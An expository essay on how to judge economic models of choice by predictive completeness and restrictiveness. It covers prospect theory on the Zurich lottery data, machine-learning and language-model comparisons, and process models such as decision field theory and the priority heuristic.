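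Boccardi criticises Beatty and Crawford's measure for ignoring how a person's own choices affect the chance of catching an inconsistency. Suppose one buyer spends all of her first 10 on milk. The same bundle would cost 20 at the later prices, so no way of spending her second 10 can contradict that choice. Another buyer spends her first 10 on bread, and a third of the points on her second budget line would contradict that choice. If both pass, Selten's measure gives them the same score, although only the second buyer could have failed.

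Selten's measure also treats predictions that are slightly wrong the same as those that are far off, and it breaks down for models that predict exact numbers. For example, a model with one parameter might predict a person's certainty equivalents for two lotteries. Each possible pair of answers is a point in a square, and varying the parameter traces a curve through it. A curve has no area, so a is 0 for both a short straight line and a curve that winds through the square so tightly that it passes close to every point. The model with the winding curve could approximately fit nearly anyone, but Selten's measure rates the two as equally strict. Einsiedler notes that parametric models in general have this problem, since they cover none of the volume of possible predictions. Real answers would also rarely fall exactly on either curve, so r would be close to 0.

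### Predictive completeness

More recent measures use the size of a model's errors instead of counting hits and misses. These errors measure what *Theory as Data Compression* calls fit, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how small they could have been. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) gives the example that astronomers can predict the movements of planets well from the features they measure, whereas past prices and returns leave most of the movement in stock prices unexplained. A model of stock prices could therefore have large errors and still be close to the best possible with those inputs.

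Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned this idea into a measure of how much of the predictable variation a theory captures. They call it completeness. It is clearer to call it predictive completeness, since it has nothing to do with complete preferences. If E stands for the average error on new data,

predictive completeness = (E of baseline − E of model) / (E of baseline − E of best possible predictor).

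The baseline is a naive rule that any sensible model should beat, such as the rule that people value a lottery at its average payout. The best possible predictor is the most accurate rule that uses the same inputs as the model.

Suppose the baseline has an error of 10, the model 5, and the best possible predictor 4. The model's predictive completeness is

(10 − 5) / (10 − 4) = 5/6 = 0.83.

The model removes only half of the baseline's error, but this is 83% of the possible improvement. Liang explains that comparing the two figures helps a modeller decide what to change. A better formula could reduce the error from 5 to 4, but getting below 4 requires new inputs, such as people's ages or the way the experimenter described the lottery.

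Researchers can use a lookup table to estimate the lowest possible error in an experiment. If many people have valued the same lottery, the table predicts their average answer, which gives the lowest squared error of any rule based on the lottery alone. Data from outside the laboratory seldom contain enough repetitions, so researchers use a flexible machine-learning algorithm instead. The algorithm may miss patterns in the data, in which case a model can score above 1.

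The score also depends on the baseline. If the baseline's error had been 6, the same model would have scored (6 − 5) / (6 − 4) = 0.5. A high score doesn't distinguish a model that captures something specific about people from one that can fit nearly any data.

### Restrictiveness

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang proposed restrictiveness to make this distinction. It measures how badly a model fits made-up examples of how people might have behaved.

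The researcher first decides which behaviour is conceivable. For lotteries, she might require that the certainty equivalent lies between the smallest and the largest prize, and that it never falls when a prize or the chance of the larger prize rises. A computer then generates many random patterns that meet these conditions. For each pattern, the researcher finds the parameter values that bring the model closest to it, and measures the remaining distance. If d is this distance,

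restrictiveness = average d for the model / average d for the baseline.

If the average distance is 3 for the model and 12 for the baseline, the restrictiveness is 3/12 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the model can reproduce every conceivable pattern, and a value of 1 means it gets no closer to them than the baseline does.

This result makes the predictive completeness of 0.83 look less impressive. The model removes 1 − 0.25 = 75% of the baseline's distance on made-up behaviour and does only slightly better on real behaviour, so most of its success could be due to its flexibility.

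The formula above follows *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026). The 2020 paper instead calculates the ratio for each simulated pattern and averages the ratios, which can give a different answer. For example, if the model's distances from two patterns are 1 and 5 and the baseline's are 2 and 22, the ratio of the averages is 3/12 = 0.25, but the average of the ratios is 0.36.

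A good model has high predictive completeness and high restrictiveness, because it fits what people do and rules out what they don't do. The two measures often conflict, however, since a more flexible model tends to fit real behaviour better. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang mention several ways to combine them, including

restrictiveness − (1 − predictive completeness),

which is 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08 in the example. They leave the choice to the researcher. Cueva regards this as a weakness and prefers description length, which always produces a ranking. But description length does so by fixing how much fit a given amount of flexibility is worth, and someone who needs a good forecast may want a different exchange rate from someone who wants an explanation.

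### Restrictiveness without a formula

Restrictiveness as defined so far requires a model whose parameters the researcher can adjust. Many predictions now come from procedures with no explicit formula. For example, a large language model can read a data set and write a program to make predictions, but nobody can list all the programs it might write.

Fudenberg, Gao and You therefore test the procedure itself. They generate a conceivable pattern, give the procedure n noiseless observations from it, and measure how far its predictions are from the pattern at other points. They repeat this for many patterns and divide the average distance by that of a baseline, as before. If the procedure reliably fits an ordinary model, the result approaches the model's restrictiveness as n grows.

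A procedure's measured restrictiveness depends on the sample size and on every detail of the procedure, including the prompt. A low value shows that the procedure can approximate many different patterns, but a high value is harder to interpret because it may only mean that the procedure learns badly. In one test on simulated consumer demand, a language model that could not run its own code had a restrictiveness of 0.87, but only one of the 200 programs it wrote successfully estimated its parameters from the data. Its high score is therefore not good evidence of strong theoretical commitments.

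### Judging a theory by its usual parameter values

Predictive completeness and restrictiveness both use the parameter values that fit best. Einsiedler objects that this leaves out part of a theory's content. Economists who use prospect theory, an account of risky choice, don't regard all its parameter values as equally likely. They expect people to distort probabilities noticeably and to value money almost in proportion to its amount, and they would use these expectations to predict the behaviour of a new group.

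Einsiedler therefore treats the values that the literature considers plausible as part of the theory. Probabilistic completeness replaces the model's lowest error with its average error over those values. Suppose that in our example the literature considers three values equally plausible, with errors of 5, 6 and 7. The average is 6, so the score falls from 0.83 to

(10 − 6) / (10 − 4) = 0.67.

The difference between 0.83 and 0.67 shows how much of the earlier score came from fitting the parameter to these particular data.

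The theory's restrictiveness now has two parts. One is the restrictiveness of its formula, which Einsiedler measures on a slightly different scale, where 1 stands for the most extreme single prediction possible. The other reflects how narrowly the plausible values concentrate the theory's predictions. If F and P are these two parts,

probabilistic restrictiveness = 1 − (1 − F) × (1 − P).

If the predictions are spread evenly over a quarter of what the formula can reach, P is 0.75. If F is 0.25, the total is 1 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.81. So a theory with a very flexible formula can make quite definite predictions.

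This approach penalises a theory for spreading its predictions. That is fair if the spread represents doubt about a typical person, but the spread could also represent differences between people. Suppose half of a group values a lottery at $30 and half at $50. A theory that predicts exactly this split describes the group correctly, even though neither prediction matches the $40 average. For such cases, Einsiedler provides separate versions of both measures, which compare the whole predicted distribution of answers with the distribution in the group.

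Einsiedler also considers a theory's scope, the set of situations it is meant to cover. The researcher gives each kind of situation a weight and averages the theory's scores, counting 0 wherever the theory makes no claim. If gains and losses have equal weight, a theory that covers only gains, with a completeness of 0.67 there, has a weighted completeness of 0.33. If the theory were extended to losses and did worse than the baseline there, scoring −0.2, the total would fall to 0.23. A broader theory therefore gains completeness only where its predictions are useful, though it gains restrictiveness wherever it rules something out.

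### What the measures leave to judgement

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang say that deciding which behaviour is conceivable rests on intuition and prior knowledge, since none of these calculations can settle it. They compare the decision to choosing the alternatives against which to judge a statistical test. To check how much it mattered for a popular model of lottery valuations, they slightly changed the distribution of simulated behaviour 100 times. The model's restrictiveness averaged 0.30 but ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. This supports their conclusion that the model is flexible, but the range is wide enough to cast doubt on comparisons between models with similar scores, unless those scores rise and fall together.

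The conditions on conceivable behaviour also contain hidden assumptions. If every simulated person prefers more money to less, a model's inability to describe a monk who would rather not have the money does not count against it.

Researchers must also decide which errors matter. If they score a model by its squared errors in dollars, lotteries with large prizes tend to dominate the score, so the model can do well overall while getting small everyday choices wrong. In their study of simulated demand, Fudenberg, Gao and You found that a more elaborate model was more accurate about products' market shares but less accurate about how price changes affect rival products. A shop forecasting sales and a regulator studying the effects of a price rise could reasonably prefer different models.

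An assumption that all the models share is harder to notice. If people value a lottery differently depending on how the experimenter words it, but the data contain only prizes and probabilities, the differences count as part of the unavoidable error. A model could then have a predictive completeness of 1 and still miss something important about how people choose.

A person asked for a certainty equivalent will give a number even if she has no settled view, just as she would pick an option in a forced choice. Expected utility, the dual theory and the lookup table all treat that number as her real preference, so comparing their errors cannot reveal the problem.

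## Do more complex models predict human choices better?

More complex models often predict human choices better, but how much better depends on what the modeller adds and what people are choosing between. Most of the evidence comes from choices between lotteries, where expected utility has well-known failures and researchers have proposed many replacements.

### How prospect theory handles the Allais choices

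In both of the Allais choices, the safer option pays $2,400 instead of $2,500 on 33 of the hundred tickets, but it also pays $2,400 on one extra ticket. Under expected utility, that extra ticket is worth the same whether it raises the chance of winning from 99% to 100%, as in the first choice, or from 33% to 34%, as in the second. Many people value it much more when it makes winning certain.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky allowed for this in prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. The theory keeps a utility function u but replaces probabilities with decision weights, which a function w calculates. If a lottery pays a larger prize x with probability p and a smaller prize y otherwise, its certainty equivalent C satisfies

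u(C) = w(p) × u(x) + (1 − w(p)) × u(y).

A common version for lotteries without losses uses

u(z) = z^α and w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The parameter α determines how quickly extra money loses its value. Someone with an α of 0.5 who doesn't distort probabilities values a coin flip between $100 and nothing at only $25. The parameter γ determines how strongly people distort probabilities. If γ is 0.5 and δ is 1, a 5% chance gets a weight of 19% and a 95% chance gets a weight of 81%, so people overrate long shots and underrate near-certainties. The parameter δ represents optimism or pessimism by raising or lowering the weight on the larger prize at every probability. If γ and δ are both 1, the theory reduces to expected utility, and if α is also 1, people value each lottery at its average payout.

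With more than two prizes, the theory ranks them from best to worst. The best prize gets the weight w of its own probability, and each further prize gets the amount by which w rises when its probability is added. Suppose α is 1, γ is 0.5 and δ is 1. Then w(0.33) = 0.4124, w(0.34) = 0.4178 and w(0.99) = 0.9087, so the first Allais gamble is worth

0.4124 × $2,500 + (0.9087 − 0.4124) × $2,400 = $2,222,

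which is less than the certain $2,400. In the second choice, the 33% chance of $2,500 is worth 0.4124 × $2,500 = $1,031 and the 34% chance of $2,400 is worth 0.4178 × $2,400 = $1,003. The theory therefore predicts both of the usual choices.

### Which parameters earn their place?

A theory with extra parameters is likely to fit the examples that inspired it. A better test comes from an experiment in Zurich in 2003, which Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper published in 2010. They asked 179 people for their certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts they considered as good as playing, for 25 lotteries. Each lottery had two possible outcomes and no losses. One paid 20 Swiss francs with a probability of 95% and otherwise nothing. Its average payout was 19 francs, but participants valued it at 15.16 francs on average, with answers ranging from 1 to 20 francs.

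Fudenberg and colleagues (2026) used the 4,459 recorded answers to compare versions of cumulative prospect theory. Each version leaves some parameters free and fixes the others at 1. The baseline for both measures is the average payout.

| Free parameters | Predictive completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| α, γ and δ (full theory) | 0.976 | 0.123 |
| α and γ | 0.976 | 0.584 |
| γ and δ | 0.951 | 0.148 |
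| α and δ (disappointment aversion) | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| γ | 0.685 | 0.737 |
| α (expected utility) | 0.249 | 0.852 |

Adding γ to expected utility is worthwhile because it raises predictive completeness from 0.249 to 0.976 and keeps the model fairly restrictive. Adding δ as well leaves completeness at 0.976 but lowers restrictiveness from 0.584 to 0.123. This is probably because α and δ have similar effects on these lotteries, since lowering either one reduces the value the model assigns to a lottery. The number of parameters is a poor guide to performance here, as the model with only γ is both more complete and more restrictive than the model with α and δ.

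The exact figures depend on how the researchers simulate behaviour. When Fudenberg and colleagues simulated it another way, the restrictiveness of the model with α and γ fell to 0.498, still far above that of the full theory, which hardly changed. But in 2020, Fudenberg and colleagues used 50 lotteries from the same source and found that a different pair, γ and δ, predicted nearly as well as the full theory while being much more restrictive. In the 2026 results, that pair is barely more restrictive than the full theory. The evidence therefore supports dropping a parameter more strongly than it supports always dropping δ.

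Two-prize lotteries are also an easy test of prospect theory. Liang notes that the theory rules out more behaviour as the number of prizes grows, so a good fit to lotteries with more prizes would be stronger evidence for it.

A theory with a predictive completeness of 0.976 can still predict individuals inaccurately. In Einsiedler's analysis of the same answers, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 8.0 francs for prospect theory and 9.5 for expected utility, and even the lookup table of average answers was off by 7.9. People value the same lottery very differently, so further improvement requires information about the person.

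### Machine learning on the same lotteries

Fudenberg and colleagues also tried several machine-learning methods on the Zurich answers. They used TabPFN as their best possible predictor, so its predictive completeness is 1 by definition. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on artificial data sets so that it can make predictions from a new table of data immediately. Two other flexible methods scored 1.002, practically the same. A program that selects and tunes machine-learning models automatically scored 0.922, and a search in which a language model wrote and compared prediction scripts scored 0.742. The two-parameter version of prospect theory did better than both automated searches and nearly as well as TabPFN, whose restrictiveness was only 0.014.

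The researchers then gave the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 the data and asked it to write the best prediction program it could. In one set-up, it had to answer in one go without running any code. In the other, it worked as an agent and could run code for up to 20 rounds before answering. Predictive completeness was almost identical, at 0.988 and 0.989, but restrictiveness was 0.328 without running code and 0.025 for the agent.

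Part of this difference is due to poor learning. Without code, 28 of the 100 programs for simulated data used fixed numbers instead of estimating anything. Their restrictiveness was 0.659, compared with 0.206 for the other 72. Restrictiveness also depended on the instructions. Without code, it fell from 0.328 to 0.183 when the model was told that it was a data scientist, although the model's accuracy on the real answers barely changed.

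On simulated behaviour, the agent used a formula from the prospect theory family only 10% of the time, compared with 92% for the set-up without code. On the real answers, both set-ups used such a formula every time. This is some evidence that the economists' formula suits these lotteries, because the agent could have used almost any other. However, the Zurich answers are public and economists have written about them for years, so the model may have learned the formula, or even the data, in training.

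### Accuracy with parameters from earlier studies

All these scores come from models fitted to other answers from the same experiment. Einsiedler's probabilistic completeness instead uses plausible parameter values from earlier literature, which for prospect theory and expected utility came mainly from a meta-analysis of 812 estimates in 166 papers. The baseline was the midpoint between the two prizes (10 francs for the lottery above), so the scores are not comparable with those in the previous table.

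| Theory | Fitted to the Zurich answers | Parameters from the literature | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.972 | 0.641 | 66% |
| Expected utility | 0.616 | 0.521 | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.626 | 0.020 | 3% |

Each percentage is a share of that theory's own fitted predictive completeness. Expected utility keeps the largest share, 85%, but prospect theory is still more accurate. The 85% is less impressive because a rule with no parameters, that people value a lottery at its average payout, scores 0.493. This is hard to distinguish from expected utility's 0.521, given standard errors of about 0.07. Disappointment aversion does about as well as expected utility when fitted to the data, but its usual parameter values predict no better than the midpoint.

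These figures may understate how useful the literature is. Einsiedler draws many sets of parameters and averages their errors. A forecaster could instead average the predictions, which never increases the squared error and often reduces it a lot. When Einsiedler drew prospect theory's parameters evenly from a wide range, the average score was −0.495, worse than the midpoint, but the average of the predictions scored 0.811. On the other hand, the meta-analysis includes the study by Bruhin and co-authors, so its estimates are not fully independent of the Zurich answers, though one study among 166 papers has little influence.

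Einsiedler also tested whether each theory could reproduce the full distribution of answers if its parameters varied between people. A score of 0 means the theory does no better than assuming that answers are spread evenly between the two prizes, and 1 means it does as well as the observed distribution. The best-fitting mixtures scored 0.890 for prospect theory, 0.532 for disappointment aversion and 0.189 for expected utility. A more complex theory may therefore be worth using to describe how people differ, even when a parameter such as δ adds nothing to predictions of the average answer.

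### Nearly 10,000 choice problems

The Zurich participants valued one lottery at a time. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues studied choices between pairs of gambles, some of which involved losses. They collected choices for 9,831 pairs, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set.

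They then used neural networks to search for the best theory of each kind. For expected utility, the network could learn almost any utility function, but it had to multiply each utility by its probability and add the products. For prospect theory, it could also learn how people weight probabilities. The least constrained network took both gambles as input and predicted what share of people would choose each, with no set rule for combining the information. Peterson and colleagues call this kind of theory context-dependent, because the value of one gamble can depend on the other. They tested all the theories on problems the networks had not been trained on.

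| Learned theory | Problems with the majority's choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Context-dependent network | 84.8% |

The learned utility function looked much like those researchers had proposed by hand, but with enough data it predicted better than any of them. Allowing for context improved predictions the most. Peterson and colleagues tested which part of the context mattered by varying what the utility of a prize could depend on. Predictions improved a lot when it could depend on the prizes in both gambles, but hardly at all when it could depend only on the other prizes in the same gamble. Adding the probabilities in both gambles made little further difference.

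The unconstrained network is hard to interpret and needs a lot of data, so the researchers also built a simpler model, the mixture of theories. It has two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and how much it uses each depends on both gambles. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts a fixed chance that people will pick the worse gamble. It predicted choices in new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data. One of its utility functions gives losses more weight than gains, and one of its weighting functions overweights small probabilities, much as in classic prospect theory.

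The best network's predictions are 3.4 percentage points more accurate than expected utility's. That difference may not matter much for forecasting, but it matters more for learning what people value, because a gamble whose value depends on the alternative has no single place on a utility scale. Peterson and colleagues found similar results with 1,000 new problems and a new group of participants.

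The ranking of models also depends on the size of the data set. With data sets as small as those in earlier studies, cumulative prospect theory beat original prospect theory, but with more data the original was slightly better. A simple model can therefore beat a more complex one merely because the data set is too small to reveal the more complex model's advantage.

In Liang's survey of similar comparisons, economic models do about as well as machine learning at predicting the value people place on lotteries with two or three prizes. The same is true for average cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to give up some of their own payoff to help the other. Economic models do much worse than machine learning for lotteries with unknown probabilities and for people's first moves in many games. Liang considers it an open question whether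 the two groups of problems differ systematically.

### Predicting choices in new settings

A forecaster often needs predictions for a setting that has no data yet. Liang describes a test of this ability, proposed by Andrews and colleagues, that fits a model to one experiment and measures its errors on another. In their tests on risky choice, flexible algorithms predicted better than economic models within an experiment but worse across experiments. The economic models had the advantage specifically when the two experiments used different lotteries.

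This may be because of how these algorithms work. A random forest, for example, divides the lotteries in its training data into groups and predicts an average answer for each. If the largest prize in that data is 150 francs, it will put a lottery with a prize of 1,000 francs in the same group as those with prizes near 150 and predict a similar value. Prospect theory has a formula for the utility of any prize, so its prediction will rise with the prize. The formula may be wrong for large sums, but the random forest's prediction will almost certainly be much too low.

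Liang also cites a study by Gechter and colleagues of conditional cash transfers, which pay families who meet conditions such as sending their children to school. In that study, economic models gave better policy recommendations for new places than flexible algorithms did. Liang cautions that researchers need more evidence to know how widely this advantage holds.

Parameter values may not carry over to a new experiment even when the formula does. Einsiedler predicted the spread of answers in the 2003 Zurich experiment using prospect-theory parameters for different types of people, taken from two other experiments by Bruhin and co-authors. The parameters from Zurich in 2006 scored 0.574, while those from Beijing in 2005 scored only 0.102. Combining the two sets raised the score to 0.696, because the Zurich types were concentrated among the higher answers to some lotteries and the main Beijing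 type among the lower ones.

### When a better fit gives worse answers

A model can also become better at fitting its data but less accurate about what its user needs to know. In a study of demand, for example, Fudenberg and colleagues simulated 200 populations of shoppers who chose among 24 breakfast cereals that differed in price, sugar content and whether they went mushy in milk. Because the shoppers were simulated, the researchers knew exactly how a price change would affect sales.

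They compared three standard economic models. Multinomial logit, the simplest, assumes that when a product becomes more expensive, the customers it loses switch to other products in proportion to those products' market shares. Suppose the price of one mushy cereal rises, while another mushy cereal has 10% of the market and a crunchy one has 30%. The model predicts that the crunchy cereal will gain three times as many of the lost customers as the other mushy one, even if the two mushy cereals are nearly identical. Nested logit avoids this by putting mushy and non-mushy products in separate groups and allowing customers to switch more readily within a group. Mixed logit allows tastes to vary between shoppers.

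The researchers fitted each model to the market shares in 100 simulated markets and then tested it on new ones. The table gives each model's error as a percentage of a baseline's error. The baseline predicts equal shares for all products and no response to prices.

| Model | Market shares | Effect of a product's price on its own sales | Effect of a product's price on rivals' sales |
|---|---|---|---|
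| Multinomial logit (4 parameters) | 18.3% | 29.9% | 26.7% |
| Nested logit (6 parameters) | 17.3% | 40.9% | 39.2% |
| Mixed logit (14 parameters) | 14.0% | 31.0% | 41.6% |
| TabPFN | 4.6% | 7.5% | 17.2% |
| Language-model agent | 2.6% | 8.2% | 10.6% |

The two richer economic models predicted market shares better than multinomial logit but were clearly worse at predicting how a price change affects rivals. Economists usually fit such models to market shares and then use the fitted model to estimate the effects of prices, so the fitting doesn't directly correct errors in those estimates. An extra parameter can improve the fit to market shares by changing the predicted response to prices in the wrong direction.

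TabPFN and the agent were more flexible than all three economic models and predicted both shares and price effects better, so flexibility alone does not make predictions worse. The results come from simulated shoppers, and mixed logit might do better with real ones. This is hard to test because real sales data do not directly show the true effect of every price on every product.

Fudenberg and colleagues could therefore test only market-share predictions on real cereal sales from 47 cities. The three economic models achieved about a sixth of TabPFN's improvement over the baseline, and the agent did slightly better than TabPFN. But the agent usually chose an ordinary logit model with a separate number for each cereal's general popularity, and the researchers had left those numbers out of their own versions. Much of the agent's advantage probably came from adding the right information to a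 simple model.

A simple model of how people play games, called level-1, assumes that players expect their opponents to move at random and so choose the action with the highest average payoff. According to Liang, a machine-learning algorithm predicted people's first moves better than the leading economic models. The researchers found that, in the games where the algorithm was right and the economic model was wrong, players tended to avoid risky actions. When they added risk aversion to the level-1 model, it matched the algorithm's accuracy and also predicted well in new games.

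## Should a model describe how people decide as well as what they choose?

Prospect theory and the neural networks trained on gambles predict which option people will choose, but not how long they will take or whether they will waver. A process model also describes the steps by which a person reaches the choice. Such models are more complex than a utility function, and the added complexity is justified only if they predict something that a utility function cannot.

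### Van Gelder's complaints

Sotala quoted van Gelder's complaints that utility theories leave out motives, changes in utility and deliberation. These complaints amount to an argument for process models. A utility function can show that a sandwich is worth more to someone at noon than at two o'clock, but it does not represent hunger, or the wavering and distress that people can go through while they decide.

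Van Gelder noticed that the complaints about motives, change and deliberation all involve time, and he asked whether they all came from the idea that people decide by calculating expected utilities. An economist can partly answer the first two by letting utility depend on when a person last ate, but must then learn how hunger works from somewhere else. This doesn't help with deliberation, because an expected utility is the same however long it takes to calculate.

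### From expected utility to decision field theory

*Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993), published two years before van Gelder's article, proposed a mathematical theory of deliberation. It starts from expected utility and adds one feature at a time, in seven stages. Panchal's lecture slides, also titled *Decision Field Theory*, illustrate the stages with a choice between two treatments for a patient who has one of two diseases. Treatment A is worth 200 if she has the first disease and −200 if she has the second. Treatment B is worth −500 if she has the first and 500 if the second.

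The first stage is ordinary expected utility, except that the weight on each disease represents the share of attention the patient gives it. If w is the first disease's share,

value of A = 200w − 200(1 − w) = 400w − 200

value of B = −500w + 500(1 − w) = 500 − 1,000w.

A is better whenever w is above 0.5. If w is 0.6, A is worth 40 and B is worth −100, so the patient always chooses A.

Real people are less consistent. In one experiment that Panchal describes, people could accept or refuse a gamble with a one-in-three chance of a prize and otherwise a loss of five cents. As the prize grew, their probability of accepting rose gradually instead of jumping from zero to one. The second stage allows for this by letting attention vary between occasions. If w is normally distributed with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, it falls below 0.5 on about 31% of occasions, and the patient then chooses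 B.

In the third stage, attention also shifts during a single decision. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the patient thinks about one disease at a time, and that each thought has a 60% chance of being about the first. A thought about the first disease favours A by 200 − (−500) = 700, and a thought about the second favours B by 700. She keeps a running total and decides when it reaches a threshold in either direction. If she needs a lead of k thoughts,

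chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)^k).

With a threshold of 700, she decides after one thought and chooses A 60% of the time. With a threshold of 2,100, she needs a lead of three thoughts, so she chooses A 77% of the time but takes 8.1 thoughts on average. With a threshold of 3,500, she chooses A 88% of the time and takes 19 thoughts on average. People can therefore choose the better option more reliably by taking longer.

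The fourth stage lets the total start at a value other than zero. Suppose the patient already knows treatment B, which gives B a head start of 1,400. With a threshold of 3,500, she now chooses A 72% of the time, but if hurrying her lowers the threshold to 2,100, she chooses A only 37% of the time and so usually chooses B.

The fifth stage changes how much earlier thoughts count. Before adding each new thought, the patient multiplies the old total by 1 − s. If s is 0.1, a thought that favours A followed by one that favours B gives a total of 0.9 × 700 − 700 = −70, which slightly favours B. Without this stage, the two thoughts would cancel out. A negative s gives early thoughts more influence.

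In the sixth stage, the consequences of an option get more attention as the person comes closer to choosing it, and attention to bad consequences rises more steeply than attention to good ones. Someone choosing between two unpleasant operations will back away from each as she is about to accept it, so she will take longer than someone choosing between two pleasant options that differ by the same amount. The last stage specifies how long each thought takes, so the theory can predict decision times in seconds.

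| Stage | Addition | What it explains | When the previous stage returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Attention varies between occasions | Inconsistent choices | The variation is zero |
| 3 | Threshold | Trade-off between speed and accuracy | One thought settles every choice |
| 4 | Starting point | Reversals under time pressure | The start is neutral |
| 5 | Growth or decay of earlier thoughts | Effects of the order of thoughts | s is zero |
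| 6 | Attention depends on closeness to choosing | Slow choices between bad options | Closeness has no effect |
| 7 | Duration of a thought | Decision times in seconds | Each thought takes one unit of time |

The full theory includes expected utility as a special case, because each stage includes the one before it. If its parameters can be adjusted freely, it can fit any set of choices at least as well as expected utility, so a better fit alone would not be evidence for it.

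The theory answers van Gelder's complaint about deliberation better than the other two because it explains why a preference wavers while someone is making up her mind. But it still takes the values of 200 and −500 as fixed inputs and does not explain why the patient cares about them.

### Decision times and deadlines

People take longer, on average, to choose the options they choose less often. A utility function doesn't predict this pattern, and neither does the simple version of the third stage, in which choices of A and B take equally long on average. Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, explain it by adding the assumption that attention stays on one attribute for a while before switching to another.

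Suppose an employee is comparing two health insurance plans and thinks about cost first because it matters most to her. If plan A is cheaper, she will often choose it quickly. She will usually choose plan B only if she is still undecided when her attention moves to quality, so choices of B tend to be slow. The difference in average decision times disappears if her attention never leaves cost, or if it switches so fast that the two attributes blend together.

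The same mechanism can reverse a preference under time pressure. If A is slightly cheaper but B has much better care, an employee with a short deadline will tend to choose A, and one with plenty of time will tend to choose B. Busemeyer and Diederich cite a 1987 study by Svenson and Edland as evidence of such reversals.

In *Decision Making*, Townsend and Busemeyer say the theory also predicts buying prices, selling prices and certainty equivalents. Panchal says the theory can explain why some people choose one gamble over another but ask a higher price for the one they rejected. An economist who treats both the choice and the price as direct measures of one utility function would have to call one of them a mistake.

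### Similar options and third options

Similar options are easier to compare than very different ones, because the same thoughts affect both options. Suppose a traveller likes a trip to Cardiff with a free lunch slightly more than the same trip without it. The average advantage is 1 point and varies with a standard deviation of 1, so she picks the lunch 84% of the time. She likes Cardiff with lunch better than Bangkok by 2 points on average, but this advantage varies more, with a standard deviation of 3, so she picks Cardiff only 75% of the time. In models where choices depend only on a single score for each option, the larger advantage would have to produce the more lopsided choices. Busemeyer and Diederich cite experiments in which people systematically broke this rule.

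Adding a third option can also change which of the original two options people prefer. Busemeyer and Diederich calculated what the theory predicts for three options with two attributes. Option A scores 5 on the first attribute and 1 on the second, B scores almost the same (4.9 and 1.1), and C scores 1 and 5. The first attribute gets 60% of the attention on average.

| Threshold | Options | A | B | C |
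|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A and C | 58% | | 42% |
| Low | A, B and C | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| High | A and C | 69% | | 31% |
| High | A, B and C | 37% | 34% | 29% |

At the low threshold, B takes nearly all of its share from A, because A and B both gain when attention is on the first attribute, while only C gains when it is on the second. C therefore moves ahead of A. At the high threshold, A stays ahead. These results are calculated from the theory, but experiments have repeatedly shown that a third option can reverse the order of the other two. The theory also predicts that the effect depends on how cautious people are.

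Some utility models can also explain this reversal, by letting each option's utility vary randomly. But in these models, adding an option can never make people choose an existing one more often. In 1982 Huber and co-authors found that it sometimes does. Decision field theory explains this by assuming that similar options compete strongly. Suppose a shopper is undecided between two cameras, and the shop adds an inferior version of the first. The inferior camera soon falls behind, and the theory assumes that this boosts the first camera because the two are similar.

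In *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001) extended decision field theory to choices among more than two options and showed that an ordinary weighted sum of attributes is a special case of it. A weighted sum will therefore work well where the options do not affect how people compare them, but it will mislead a shop that wants to predict how adding a camera will affect sales.

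### Can we recover the parameters from data?

Choices alone do not determine the theory's parameters. Suppose 60% of one patient's thoughts favour A, and she needs a lead of four thoughts before choosing. A less cautious patient needs a lead of only two, but 69% (9/13) of her thoughts favour A. Both choose A 84% of the time, so a researcher who sees only their choices cannot tell the cautious patient's weaker preference from the hasty patient's stronger one. A researcher who fits a standard utility model with random errors will conclude that the two patients feel equally strongly.

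Decision times help tell the two patients apart, because the cautious patient needs 13.4 thoughts on average and the hasty one needs 3.5. But if each of the hasty patient's thoughts took nearly four times as long, their average times would match too. The researcher would then need the full spread of times, or choices made under several deadlines. Even with unlimited data, the researcher could not determine the absolute size of the values, because multiplying the values, the threshold and the starting point by ten changes none of the predictions.

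Busemeyer and Diederich defend the extra parameters by arguing that the same parameters have to predict the choice probabilities at every deliberation time. This is a good argument when an experimenter varies the time available, but it does not help anyone who has only a list of purchases and wants to know what the buyer was thinking.

### The priority heuristic

A process model can also be much simpler than expected utility. In 2006 Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people choose between gambles without adding or multiplying anything. For gambles that cannot lose money, the rule has three steps:

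1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the larger one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest gain. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the largest gain.

In the first step, people round the tenth to a convenient number such as 10, 20 or 50. Gambles with more than two outcomes may need a fourth comparison.

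The heuristic predicts both of the usual Allais choices. When the options are $2,400 for certain and a gamble that might pay nothing, the smallest gains differ by $2,400, far more than a tenth of $2,500, so people take the certain sum. In the other choice, both gambles might pay nothing, with chances of 66% and 67%. That difference is too small to matter, so people choose the gamble that could pay $2,500.

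The heuristic also predicts some intransitive choices that decision field theory cannot. In an experiment by Amos Tversky, one gamble gave a 29% chance of $5.00, and each of four others had a slightly smaller prize and a slightly higher chance than the one before. Participants usually preferred the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, choosing $5.00 over $4.75 in 65% of cases. But in 63% of cases they preferred a 46% chance of $4.00 to the 29% chance of $5.00. The heuristic reproduces this cycle because it treats a 4-point difference in the chances as too small to count, but not a 17-point difference. However, the percentages are averages over participants, and majority preferences can form a cycle even if each participant has a consistent ranking.

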